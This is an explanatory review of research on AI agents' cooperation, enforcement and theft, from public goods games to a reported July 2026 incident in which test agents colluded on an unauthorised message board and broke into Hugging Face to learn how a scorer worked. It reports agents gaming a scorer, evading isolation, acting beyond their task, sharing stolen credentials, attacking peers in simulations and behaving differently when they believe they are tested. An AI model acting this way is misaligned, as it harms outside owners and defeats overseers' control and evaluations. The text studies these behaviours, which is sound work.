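Several other experiments test whether agents will support enforcement when it uses up their own resources. Many use a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group would do best if everyone contributed. In some versions, players can pay to fine one another.

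*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group that allowed fines and one that did not. People given the same choice in a 2006 experiment increasingly moved to the group with fines, even if they had preferred the other at first. *PAVE* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that GPT-4o agents also joined the group with fines and cooperated. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose the group without fines and exploited it. They may have treated the game as a textbook problem, whose standard answer is to contribute nothing. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that more capable agents will volunteer for shared enforcement.

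Fines may not even have the intended effect. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), contributions fell slightly when agents could punish others, whereas among people the option to punish sustains contributions. Agents that contributed more were also punished more. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Such agents would be unlikely to start a feud, but they would also be bad at deterring thieves by retaliating. A program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers and may have misread some of them.

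Results for capable models are more encouraging when resources are shared. According to *PAVE*, weaker models without enforcement used up a common resource within a few rounds, while the most capable ones preserved it. In another experiment, groups of GPT-4 agents that elected a leader survived longer and were better off than groups without one. Gupta (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, removed explicit rewards and let agents punish one another and copy successful neighbours. Models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. Greater ability therefore seems to help agents preserve a commons, but it may also help them exploit one another.

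### Stories, incentives and tests

In the test of extreme scarcity, one agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, including many stories about desperate survivors. Masumori and Ikegami think human writing has taught the models a survival instinct. But the message would also fit a robot in a novel, and a simpler possibility is that the models recognise the kind of scene they are in and continue it.

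Whether an agent is only acting out a robbery may not matter much to the victim, who loses the money either way if the agent controls a real bank account. But it does affect predictions, because if agents rob when a situation resembles a survival story, the robbery rate in a simulation about starvation is a poor guide to how an agent that processes invoices will behave, even if it is short of computing time.

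The theory of theft also predicts that agents will steal less as the expected penalty rises, but these simulations hardly test this. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a world in which researchers could do so. Each attempted robbery takes one unit of the robber's health, and a failed attempt can bring a further penalty. Researchers could vary both and see whether robbery falls when it stops being profitable. There is some evidence that rewards affect how agents treat others. *PAVE* cites a 2023 study in which agents played 134 text adventures and regularly deceived or harmed others when this increased their score.

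An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When agents were given the "game" sentence, which said that their world was not real, GPT-4o attacked less often and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often. Researchers therefore cannot assume that real behaviour would be more violent, or less. In July 2026, a large group of agents that knew they were in a test broke into a real company's computers.

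### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR's investigators worked with Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who says the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat.

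Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a way to make an automated scorer pass them, and mistakenly believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This partly fits Omohundro's argument about useful intermediate aims, because the agents thought the break-in would help them get a passing score. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some also joined because they were inclined to help their peers.

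The agents cooperated against outside owners and did not rob one another. METR describes them sharing credentials, discoveries and tools. Robbery would have gained them little, because most of what they held was information they could copy, and one agent's passing score did not prevent another from passing. It would have been a harder test of their cooperation if computing time had been scarce and each agent could have seized another's.

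The agents had some rival resources, since many of them depended on the same equipment. To avoid interfering with one another, they developed conventions such as naming an "owner" and posting "HOLD" or "VETO". These conventions worked like simple property rights without an outside enforcer, but they sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that would help the group, as members of Shulman's superorganisms would. But the agents that recruited volunteers often approached those with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it already had no chance of passing. Such an agent had very little to lose, so the episode does not show that it would sacrifice something it valued.

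METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the tools often made mistakes. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

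### Theft between deployed agents

None of these studies and reports documents a language-model agent in ordinary use taking credentials or money from another such agent. The thefts in *Emergence World* happened in a simulation, and the agents in the July incident took from companies. Trading bots rob one another on public blockchains, but the documented cases involve specialised programs working for human owners.

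Such thefts could be hard to recognise. If one company's agent tricked another company's agent into revealing a password, the second company would probably report a break-in and might never learn that an AI system had carried it out. Investigators would need records from both companies to establish which agent took what and whether a person had told it to.
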